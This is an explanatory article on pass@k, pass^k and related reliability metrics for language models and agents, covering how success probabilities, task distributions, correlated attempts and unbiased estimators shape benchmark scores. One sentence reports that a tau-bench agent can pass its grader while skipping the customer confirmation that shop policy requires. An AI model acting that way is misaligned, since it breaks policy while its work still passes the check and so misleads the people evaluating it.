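# How pass@k and similar metrics track the probability of success in repeated attempts

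## Success probability, repeated attempts and the metrics built on them

Pass@k is the probability that an AI system solves a problem in at least one of k tries, averaged over a set of problems. Researchers use it mostly for language models that write code, solve mathematics problems or work as agents, which call software tools and take several steps on a user's behalf. They often report it alongside pass@1, the chance of success with a single try, and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k tries succeed.

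A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, such as coding problems. An attempt is one output the system produces for one task, and a run is one attempt at every task in the benchmark. A grader marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. It may be unit tests (small programs that check what other code does), an answer key, or a second model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a developer guide Anthropic published in January 2026, uses "trial" where other texts use "attempt" or "sample".

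### Why attempts at the same task differ

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands, and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At a high temperature, unlikely tokens come up more often, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token.

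One different token can change everything after it, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. In an agent, this can change the actions taken as well as the wording. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives the same message more than once. The agent may open one attempt with a clarifying question, open another by looking at the customer's account, and in a third recommend passing the case to a human.

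A model's answers can vary even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the sum: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Such differences are usually tiny inside a model, but they can change which token it picks when two candidates are almost tied, as sometimes happens. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one answer the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in another answer to the same question "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The worst case was a small reasoning model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the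 twelve set-ups with a common 16-bit number format, and of zero with a 32-bit one.

Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, rejects that explanation because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time. It attributes the changes to server load, since a busier server works on larger batches and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds. The lab's engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With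 routines whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. That settles the question for one type of machine, but *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the results of such routines still depend on the chip's architecture.

An agent's chance of success also depends on its environment. Web pages change, databases fill up, and programs run out of time or memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six different limits on computing resources. The model scored 6 percentage points higher under the loosest limit than under the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. Beyond that point, the agent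 could use heavier methods, such as installing large software libraries, and began to solve tasks it had failed before, so the extra resources in effect changed what the benchmark tested rather than just reducing noise.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the combined effect of all these sources of randomness on coding agents. They ran each of twelve configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with unit tests, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The highest and lowest scores from ten runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not make scores more consistent. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

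### The success probability of a task

The outcome of a single attempt is therefore a matter of chance, like the toss of a weighted coin. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) give each task a success probability p, the chance that one attempt passes, for a fixed system and a fixed grader. This probability is generally unknown, but it stays the same across attempts even though the outcomes vary.

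"System" here includes the temperature, the tools and the resource limits as well as the model, because a change in any of them can change p. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved on average 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and only 20.4% at temperature zero, with the same agent software. The value of p doesn't describe the task alone, because it will differ for another model, or for the same model under a stricter grader.

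If a system passes a task with probability p = 0.2 on each attempt, its pass@1 for that task is 0.2. Five attempts all fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so pass@5, the probability that at least one passes, is about 0.67. Pass^5, the probability that all five pass, is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003 (roughly one in 3,000). A benchmark's pass@k or pass^k is the average of these per-task values, which evaluators have to estimate from a limited number of attempts because they do not know p.

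The arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, meaning the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. Test designers have to arrange this for agents. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, in which every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the company's database. Without the reset, a refund issued in the first attempt would still be in the database during the second.

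### Where the metrics came from

Pass@k comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a description. Much early work scored generated code by its textual similarity to a reference solution, which penalises correct programs that look different. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) instead translated pseudocode into C++ and ran the result against test cases. Its main measure was "success rate at B", the share of programs the system got right within a budget of B trials. With 100 trials the best method solved 44.7%, against about a quarter when it used only the model's top-ranked translation. The measure differs slightly from modern pass@k because its trials searched down a ranked list of candidates instead of being drawn independently.

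Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credited pass@k to Kulal and colleagues and gave it its present form, with many independent samples per task. The paper introduced OpenAI's Codex, a language model further trained on public code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. Its probability of success on a single attempt, p, varied widely between problems. It was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple scrambling of a string. Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one of their smaller models it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. Coding benchmarks have since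 moved from single functions to whole repositories, and on SWE-bench Verified, according to Anthropic, language models went from 40% to above 80% in a year.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, a newer metric than pass@k, for customer service, where an agent that gets a request right only occasionally is of little use. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent talks to it and edits a database. The grader compares the final database with the one correct end state and checks the agent's replies for the required information. A pass is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for proper service to the customer. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass without providing proper service, for example by issuing a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

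GPT-4o, among the best models at the time, succeeded on about 61% of the retail attempts, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Models have improved a great deal since, but the gap remains on harder tasks. On the benchmark of Li and colleagues, with 20 attempts per task, Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%. The smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@20 of 89.35%, a pass@1 of 51.70% and a pass^20 of 10.93%, so it could look strong, middling or poor depending on which metric a reader saw.

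### Which score fits which use

Pass@1 suits cases where the user sees only one answer. Chen and colleagues mention autocomplete, where the programmer wants a single suggestion and there are no tests to run. Pass^k suits a service that many people rely on for the same task. For example, an agent that succeeds three times in four has only about a 42% chance of serving three customers in a row correctly.

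Pass@k suits repeated attempts only when something can identify an attempt that worked. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of choosing the best of k samples with the help of an oracle that knows the unit tests. In their results for Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, most of the gain from repeated attempts depended on that oracle. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts and the unit tests to choose among them. With the model's own average confidence in its tokens as the basis for choosing among the 100, it solved 44.5%.

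In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, a blog post of January 2026, Amazon Web Services engineer Marc Brooker argues that the metric makes weak systems look good. He compares an agent to a twenty-sided die that passes only when it lands on one particular face. The die succeeds on 5% of rolls, but its pass@25 is 72% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. Brooker calls the metric "exponentially forgiving", since almost any system scores well at some fairly low k. Users are less forgiving, and someone who gets one good result in ten tries concludes that the agent is junk. For work with several steps that must all succeed, Brooker thinks pass^k is a much better measure.

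Brooker allows an exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human in the loop, where a linear increase in cost reduces the failure rate exponentially. Yao and colleagues had made much the same distinction when they introduced pass^k. They considered pass@k suitable for work such as code generation, where unit tests give good verification and extra attempts help to discover a solution. If attempts can be checked easily and reliably, 99 failures use some computing time, but nobody has to look at them. The objection is then much weaker, although it remains a good reason to report pass@1 as well.

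Pass@k can mislead when failed attempts do damage. A real airline cannot restore its database before each retry, as a test environment can. In about a tenth of the failures that Li and colleagues classified, averaged across models, the agent successfully changed a record but left it in the wrong state. Such an error does not lower pass@k if another attempt succeeds, but it would do harm in a live booking system.

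### How success probabilities spread over a benchmark

A benchmark score is an average, so quite different collections of tasks can produce the same score. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 0.665 on 507 tasks. If p were 0.665 on every task, the chance of 20 passes out of 20 would be about 0.03% on each. The measured figure was 47.53%, so the model must be close to certain of success on a large share of the tasks and much weaker on others.

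Milletarì and Kundu describe this spread as a distribution of p across tasks and illustrate it with an example in which three quarters of the tasks have p = 0.2 and one quarter have p = 0.8. The pass@1 is the mean, 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, although no task has a success probability near 0.35. The weights depend on the choice of tasks and the probabilities on how well the system performs them, so changing either the mix of tasks or the model can shift the distribution. The distribution can't be observed directly. With only a few attempts per task, even tasks with identical p will show different pass rates, so the observed spread reflects chance as well as real differences in p.

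A second benchmark in which every task has p = 0.35 would have the same pass@1, but its pass^5 would be about 0.005, compared with 0.08 for the benchmark with two groups. Nearly all of the repeated successes in the two-group benchmark come from the easier quarter of its tasks.

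## How the success probability of each task turns into pass@k

### The curve for a single task

If a system passes a task with probability p, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for a single task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The slope of this curve is its derivative with respect to p, k(1 − p)^(k−1), which is roughly how many percentage points pass@k gains when p rises by one point. The factor k is there because the rise applies to all k attempts. The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, since only then does an extra pass change whether the task is solved. The table gives pass@k for four values of p, with the slope in brackets.

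| p | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 (1) | 0.096 (9.1) | 0.634 (37) |
| 0.1 | 0.1 (1) | 0.651 (3.9) | 0.99997 (0.003) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (1) | 0.999 (0.02) | 1.000 (almost 0) |
| 0.9 | 0.9 (1) | 1.000 (almost 0) | 1.000 (almost 0) |

Plotted against p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, pass@1 is a straight line. Pass@10 rises steeply when p is small and flattens as p grows. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 0.56 to pass@10, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.001. With 100 attempts, the curve is steep only when p is close to zero. The slope of pass@10 falls below 1 at a p of about 0.23, and that of pass@100 at about 0.045. Above those points, a small change in p changes pass@k less than it changes pass@1.

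When p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk), so pass@k depends almost entirely on the product pk. If pk is 1, pass@k is about 0.63, which is why the table has similar values for p = 0.01 with 100 attempts and p = 0.1 with 10.

### Why the average comes last

For a benchmark of T tasks with success probabilities p₁ to p_T, pass@k is the mean of the separate values:

pass@k = (1/T) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k].

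Almost every evaluation reports pass@1, which is the mean of the pᵢ. Putting that mean into the single-task formula overestimates pass@k for k of 2 or more, unless p is the same on every task. The formula's curve is concave, meaning that its slope falls as p rises, so a task above the mean adds less to pass@k than a task equally far below the mean takes away. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, the rule that a concave function's value at the mean is at least as large as the mean of its values.

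In the earlier example with p = 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks and 0.8 on the rest, the mean is 0.35, and the shortcut gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.65⁵ = 0.88. The correct value is 0.75 × 0.672 + 0.25 × 0.9997, or about 0.75.

The error can be about as large on a real benchmark. For Qwen3.8-27B on the business tasks of Li and colleagues, the shortcut gives a pass@20 of nearly 100% from a pass@1 of 51.70%. The measured pass@20 was 89.35%, because the model failed all 20 attempts on 54 of the 507 tasks.

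Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied how large a model should be if its users will sample from it many times. This required forecasting pass@k for models that nobody had trained yet. Existing methods could predict a model's average accuracy from its size and amount of training data, but putting that average into the formula would have overestimated pass@k. They therefore predicted a Beta distribution of success probabilities between 0 and 1 for each model and averaged the formula over it.

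### Two models with the same pass@1

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) uses two imaginary models to show how much an average can hide. Model A has p = 0.5 on every task, while model B has p = 1 on half of the tasks and p = 0 on the other half. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With five attempts, A solves any given task at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, while B still solves only its own half, so pass@5 is 0.97 for A and 0.50 for B. B scores higher on pass^5, the probability that all five attempts succeed, which is 0.50 for B and 0.5⁵, or 0.03, for A.

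With two attempts the trade-off is exact. For any p, p² equals 2p minus 1 − (1 − p)², and averaging over tasks gives

pass^2 = 2 × pass@1 − pass@2.

If two models have the same pass@1, the one with the higher pass@2 has a lower pass^2 by the same amount. For larger k this trade-off is only approximate, and one model can occasionally score higher on both metrics.

Real models can come close to this example. On the benchmark of Li and colleagues, Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra had pass@1 scores of 57.37% and 58.31%, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score, but their pass^20 scores were 17.60% and 46.89%. Kimi-K3, which resembles model A, also had the highest pass@20 of all the models tested, at 93.89%. GPT-6 Astra resembled model B on a second benchmark too. *CausalDS* (2026), which tests causal reasoning in data analysis, includes a set of 45 tasks with ten attempts each. On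 the tasks in this set graded pass or fail, GPT-6 Astra's pass@k and pass^k stayed nearly level and close together as k rose, which can happen only if p is near 0 or near 1 on most tasks. For GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, the two curves were already far apart at k = 5.

### Cover@τ, and pass@k as an average of it

Dragoi and colleagues propose using a score called Cover@τ to look at the whole distribution of p. For a threshold τ between 0 and 1, Cover@τ is the share of tasks whose success probability is at least τ. For model A, it is 1 for every τ up to 0.5 and 0 beyond. For model B, it is 0.5 for every τ above zero. The curves cross at 0.5, so A solves more tasks when the required reliability is low, and B solves more when it is high.

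Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ. The proof begins with a single task. A function that starts at zero equals the integral of its own slope, so

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀^p k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ.

The integral can run all the way to 1 if its contents are multiplied by an indicator that equals 1 when p ≥ τ and 0 otherwise. Averaging both sides over all tasks turns the left-hand side into the benchmark's pass@k. On the right, the only part that differs between tasks is the indicator, and its average is the share of tasks with p ≥ τ, which is Cover@τ. Therefore

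pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ.

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) add up to 1 over the interval and are the density of Beta(1, k), the distribution of the smallest of k numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If each attempt draws such a number and passes when it is no larger than p, then at least one of k attempts passes exactly when the smallest of the k numbers is no larger than p. Pass@k is therefore the expected value of Cover@τ when the threshold τ is the smallest of k such numbers.

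For k = 1 all thresholds have equal weight, so the average is the area under the Cover@τ curve, which equals the mean of p, or pass@1. As k grows, the weight shifts towards lower thresholds. Half of it lies below τ = 0.067 for k = 10, and below τ = 0.007 for k = 100. In the limit pass@k becomes the share of tasks with p above zero, because (1 − p)^k approaches zero for any positive p and stays at 1 when p is zero. A task that the system solves once in a million attempts then counts as much as one it always solves. Dragoi and colleagues conclude that pass@k at large k is a misleading measure of which problems a model can really solve, particularly where a lucky guess can pass.

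If model X has a Cover@τ at least as high as model Y's at every threshold, X's pass@k is at least as high at every k, because pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ with no negative weights. The converse is false. Model A equals model B in pass@1 and beats it in pass@k for every larger k, but B has the higher Cover@τ at every threshold above 0.5, an advantage that the pass@k ranking hides.

Dragoi and colleagues therefore regard Cover@τ as more informative than pass@k. They are right about rankings and about pass@k at any single k. In principle, the exact values of pass@k for all k contain the same information as the Cover@τ curve. They give every moment of the distribution (the averages of (1 − p), (1 − p)² and so on), and the moments determine a distribution on a bounded interval. But evaluators only have estimates for a limited range of k.

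Their summary measure for comparing two models is less convincing. It is the area between the two Cover@τ curves where one model's curve is above the other's. This area is 0.25 both for A over B and for B over A, which they interpret as similar performance. But the difference between the two areas always equals the difference in pass@1, so the tie shows only that A and B have the same pass@1. The size of the areas is more useful, because it measures how differently the two models' successes are distributed across tasks.

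Crossings as extreme as that of A and B are probably uncommon at small k. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 models on four sets of olympiad-style mathematics problems, with 80 attempts per problem. On the hardest set, the ranking by pass@2 had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.937 with the ranking by mean accuracy. If there were no ties, about six of the 190 pairs of models are ordered differently in the two rankings. This close agreement is unsurprising because the weights for k = 2 still cover the whole range of thresholds, and it does not carry over to k = 100.

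### Other scores from the same distribution

Pass^k applies a different curve, p^k, to the same success probabilities. Its slope, kp^(k−1), is close to zero for unreliable tasks and steep near p = 1. The same proof shows that pass^k is also a weighted average of Cover@τ. The weights, kτ^(k−1), are largest near τ = 1, and for k = 10, half of the weight lies above τ = 0.93. As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks that the system never fails. Because the curve is convex (its slope rises with p), using the mean of p in the formula underestimates pass^k, rather than overestimating it as with pass@k.

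Between the two extremes lies G-Pass@k, introduced by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*. It is the probability that at least a share τ of k attempts pass. For one task and a required number of passes m (τ × k, rounded up), the binomial formula gives

G-Pass@k = Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k−j), summed over j from m to k,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k attempts pass. When τ is close to 0, one pass is enough and the score is pass@k. When τ is 1, every attempt must pass and the score is pass^k. Intermediate thresholds produce an S-shaped curve. If 12 of 16 attempts have to pass, for example, a task with p = 0.6 meets the standard with probability 0.17 and a task with p = 0.9 with probability 0.98. As k grows the S becomes a sharp step at p = τ, and G-Pass@k turns into Cover@τ, apart from any tasks whose p is exactly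 τ.

Liu and colleagues tested models with 48 attempts per problem on LiveMathBench, a set of competition and exam problems. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, scored 76.3% when half of 16 attempts had to pass and 48.3% when all of them did. DeepSeek R1, released a few months later, scored 83.6% and 69.5%. Requiring all 16 attempts to pass instead of half widened the gap between the models from 7 points to 21.

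When they have no grader to pick out a correct answer, many systems use majority voting, which samples several answers to a question and returns the most common one. This fits the scheme only in part. If the correct answer needed more than half of the votes to win, the outcome would depend only on the number of correct answers, and p would determine its probability. Dragoi and colleagues treat this form of majority voting as equivalent to Cover@0.5, which is true in the limit of many votes. But in practice the most common answer usually wins even with less than half of the votes, so the result also depends on how the remaining votes are split among the wrong answers.

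*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which 8 of 20 stored answers to a question are correct, and 9 answers drawn at random are put to a vote. If the 12 wrong answers are all the same, the vote is right 20.5% of the time, because the correct answer needs five of the nine votes. This rises to 97.8% if the wrong answers are all different, because two correct votes are then enough to win. In both cases, the success rate is 40% and the chance that at least one of the nine answers is correct is 99.9%.

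Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured the effect on 500 competition mathematics problems, using 256 answers to each from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model released in 2024. At least one answer was correct on 88% of the problems. The model had a success probability above one half on only 20% of them, but the most common answer was correct on 45%. So on more than half of the problems that voting got right, the model was usually wrong, but its errors varied enough that the correct answer was still the most common. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that when a single wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, the chance that the vote is right falls to zero as the number of votes grows, even though pass@k on the same problem rises to 1.

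### When attempts are not independent

All of these formulas assume that attempts are independent, which is false when several attempts share a hidden condition. Suppose an agent relies on an outside search service that works well on half the days. The agent passes a task with probability 0.9 on a good day and 0.1 on a bad day, so over many days a single attempt passes half the time. An evaluator makes five attempts, all on the same day.

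| | Good day | Bad day | Average of the two | Independent formula with p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| pass^5 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Making all five attempts on the same day lowers pass@5 and raises pass^5. If the evaluator had made each attempt on a separate, randomly chosen day, the formulas that assume independent attempts would have been correct.

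*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that a shared hidden condition always works in this direction, and gives a common prompt template and the state of a cache (stored results that a system reuses) as examples. The proof applies Jensen's inequality again. Variation in the hidden condition affects the attempts at one task in the same way as variation in task difficulty affects the average over a benchmark.

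This similarity makes dependence hard to detect. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends comparing the measured pass^k with the k-th power of pass@1, and treating a much higher pass^k as a warning that attempts are not independent draws with one fixed p. Over a whole benchmark, differences in task difficulty can produce such a gap by themselves, as with Claude Opus 5, so evaluators have to make the comparison task by task. They also need attempts from several occasions, because on any single day the pass rate is about 0.9 or about 0.1, and neither looks unusual.

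Bay and Yearick had five separate sessions of 256 answers to each of their 500 problems. Across all problems, the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same problem was 0.40. Nearly all of it came from some problems being harder than others, which the task-by-task formula already takes into account. Differences between sessions contributed only 0.0007. Treating attempts at the same problem as independent is therefore a very good approximation for a model that answers mathematics questions without tools.

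Test set-ups can still introduce dependence. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) compared runs with independent draws to runs that shared random seeds or prompts. The pattern of right and wrong answers departed from independence in every run with a shared seed or prompt and in none of the others, but the test does not show whether the dependence is between questions or between repeated attempts. An agent's attempts can share state unnoticed in more ways, because agents rely on outside services. *The Retry Tax* (2026) cautions that resetting an agent's prompt and workspace does not prove that the model provider's caches are empty.

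A common way to express the loss is as an effective number of attempts, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the task. In the search-service example, ρ is 0.64, so five attempts count as about 1.4. Bay and Yearick show that the formula is exact for the precision of a measured pass rate, so five attempts on one day estimate the long-run rate only as precisely as 1.4 independent ones would. *UpSkill* (2026), which trains models to give more varied answers, also applies the formula to pass@k but calls it crude. In the search-service example, it would give a pass@5 of 0.62, while the true value is 0.70.

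Another kind of dependence between attempts can raise pass@k above the value the formula gives. Suppose a system picks at random between two methods, only one of which works. Then p is 0.5, and two independent attempts give a pass@2 of 0.75. If the system always switches methods after a failure, its pass@2 is 1. An agent that sees why its last attempt failed may also raise its pass@k this way. Its chance of success then changes from one attempt to the next, so, as *The Retry Tax* points out, evaluators have to test such retries in sequence or model the sequence.

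## Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

Evaluators estimate pass@k and pass^k from the number of attempts n and the number of passes c on each task, because they can't observe the task's success probability p directly.

### Averaging over subsets of the attempts

Suppose a model passes a task in 2 of 10 attempts and the evaluator wants its pass@5. One option is to put the observed pass rate of 0.2 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 0.672. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate. Chen and colleagues used a different calculation in their Codex paper, and it has become the standard one. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten recorded attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only failures. The other choices contain at least one pass, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778. In general,

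estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n − c, k) is zero if fewer than k attempts failed.

Any five attempts chosen without regard to their outcomes are independent, so the probability that they include at least one pass is 1 − (1 − p)^5. As Milletarì and Kundu explain, the estimate is the average result over every subset of five attempts, so its expected value is also 1 − (1 − p)^5, whatever p is. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the evaluator repeated the whole test many times.

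The plug-in estimate is too low on average because it in effect draws attempts with replacement. It puts the probability that all five attempts fail at (8/10)^5, or 0.328. The subset calculation gives 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6, or 0.222, because the same failure can't be drawn twice. With replacement, five draws usually contain fewer than five different attempts, so they have fewer chances to include a pass.

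The table gives both estimates of pass@5 for a task with p = 0.2, where the true value is 0.672.

| Passes in 10 attempts | Probability | Subset estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.201 | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 or more | 0.033 | 0.996 to 1 | 0.969 to 1 |
| Average | | 0.672 | 0.594 |

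With exactly two passes, the plug-in estimate happens to be right and the subset estimate is too high, but the evaluator doesn't know that two is the typical count. Averaged over all possible counts, the plug-in estimate is about 8 percentage points too low. The cause is again Jensen's inequality, here applied to chance variation in the observed pass rate instead of differences between tasks. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also showed that the plug-in estimate is biased and the subset estimate is not. The difference between the two estimates disappears when n is much larger than k.

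For pass^k, the corresponding estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of subsets in which every attempt passed. If 8 of 10 attempts pass, this gives a pass^5 of 56/252, or 0.222, while the plug-in estimate is 0.8⁵, or 0.328. The plug-in estimate is biased upward because p^k is convex. For a task with p = 0.8, the plug-in estimate of pass^5 from ten attempts averages 0.406, while the true value is 0.328. Using plug-in estimates for both metrics therefore makes an agent look more consistent than it is and less likely to succeed with retries.

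Both subset estimates need at least k attempts. If the number of attempts n is smaller than k, no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists, because the expected value of anything calculated from n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k has degree k. Estimating pass@k for k larger than n requires assumptions about how p varies between tasks.

### Test cases are not attempts

The formula is correct only if n counts separate attempts at the whole task. *Beyond Pass@k: Measuring Reliability and Security of Agentic Code Generation* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes code that used the number of unit tests as n. Suppose one agent submits a program that passes 4 of its 10 tests, and another submits a program that passes 2 of 5. With tests counted as attempts, the formula gives a pass@5 of 0.976 for the first agent and 1.000 for the second. These figures are actually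 the chances that five tests picked at random include at least one that the program passed. Both programs failed, so each agent has made one attempt with no passes, and one attempt is too few to estimate pass@5.

On ten tasks with three simulated agents and eight attempts per task, this mistake produced scores of 0.959 to 0.975. The correct calculation gave 0.125 for one agent and zero for the other two. Jiang and colleagues call the error current practice, but they demonstrate it only in their own benchmark software, so it is unclear how common it is. They also ran a real coding agent on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its programs passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests for each task, but only one of the five passed all of them. Partial test results can therefore be a very poor guide to whether an attempt succeeded.

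### How much the estimate varies

The estimate for a single task can vary a lot from one set of n attempts to the next, and its exact variance follows from how much the subsets overlap. Each attempt fails with probability q = 1 − p. The estimate is one minus the share of subsets that contain only failures. That share is an average over subsets, and the variance of an average is the mean covariance over all pairs of its terms, including each term paired with itself. The calculation therefore needs the covariance for two subsets that have r attempts in common.

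Two such subsets contain 2k − r different attempts between them, and all of these fail with probability q^(2k−r). For subsets with nothing in common the probability would be q^(2k), and the covariance is the difference between the two. The chance that two randomly chosen subsets share exactly r attempts is C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r)/C(n, k). Therefore

variance = Σ [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r)/C(n, k)] × (q^(2k−r) − q^(2k)), summed over r from 1 to k.

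Milletarì and Kundu derive the same expression for pass^k, with p in place of q. The expression is a special case of a theory of subset averages that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948.

For a task with p = 0.2 and a true pass@5 of 0.672, the formula gives these standard errors.

| Attempts (n) | Standard error of the pass@5 estimate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.19 |
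| 50 | 0.12 |

When n is close to k, the subsets of k attempts overlap heavily, so averaging over them hardly reduces the noise. When n equals k, there is only one subset, and the estimate is 1 if any attempt passed and 0 otherwise. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that for large n the variance approaches k²p(1 − p)^(2k−1)/n, which is the variance of the observed pass rate, p(1 − p)/n, multiplied by the square of the slope of the pass@k curve. Estimates are therefore noisiest where the curve is steep and very stable once pass@k is close to 1.

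Evaluators still often set k equal to n. Li and colleagues report pass@20 from 20 attempts per task. *SALT* (2026), a paper on training language models by reinforcement learning, reports pass@8 from eight attempts, averaged over five runs of the evaluation to reduce noise. Pooling the 40 attempts and averaging over all subsets of eight would have been slightly more precise, reducing the standard error from 0.22 to 0.19 for a task with p = 0.1.

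### When every attempt fails

If none of the n attempts passes, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k up to n. The usual estimate of its standard error is also zero, because evaluators calculate it by putting the observed pass rate into the variance formula. Milletarì and Kundu warn that these zeros don't show that the true probability of success is zero.

When all n attempts fail, an upper bound on p is more informative than an estimate of zero. The largest p consistent with n failures at the 95% confidence level satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where the left side is the probability that all n attempts fail. For 20 attempts, this gives p = 0.139. At this upper bound, pass@n is 1 − 0.05, or 95%, for any n, so a task with an estimated pass@20 of zero from 20 attempts could have a true pass@20 of 95%.

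For smaller k, the bound on pass@k is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). After 20 straight failures, the bound on pass@5 is 53%, and bringing it below 10% would take 143 straight failures. The same argument applies when every attempt succeeds. An agent that passes 20 times out of 20 has an estimated pass^20 of 1, but its p could be as low as 0.861, in which case its true pass^20 would be 5%.

Qwen3.8-27B failed all 20 attempts on 54 tasks, but it may well be able to solve some of them, since a task with p = 0.1 fails 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. The benchmark's pass@20 is still an unbiased estimate, because other tasks with a low p happened to pass once and count as fully solved. The average can be about right even though each task's estimate is either 0 or 1, and many of these are far from the task's true pass@20.

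### Few attempts and few tasks

More attempts make the estimate for each task more precise, but they don't make up for a small number of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of noise with the law of total variance. They treat the T tasks of a benchmark as independent draws from a larger population of tasks, each with n attempts. For the mean pass rate this gives

variance = [variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p)/n]/T.

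Extra attempts reduce only the second term in the brackets, while extra tasks reduce both. The variance of pass@k and pass^k estimates can be split the same way. The first term is then the variance between tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k for pass@k or p^k for pass^k, and the second is the subset-overlap variance.

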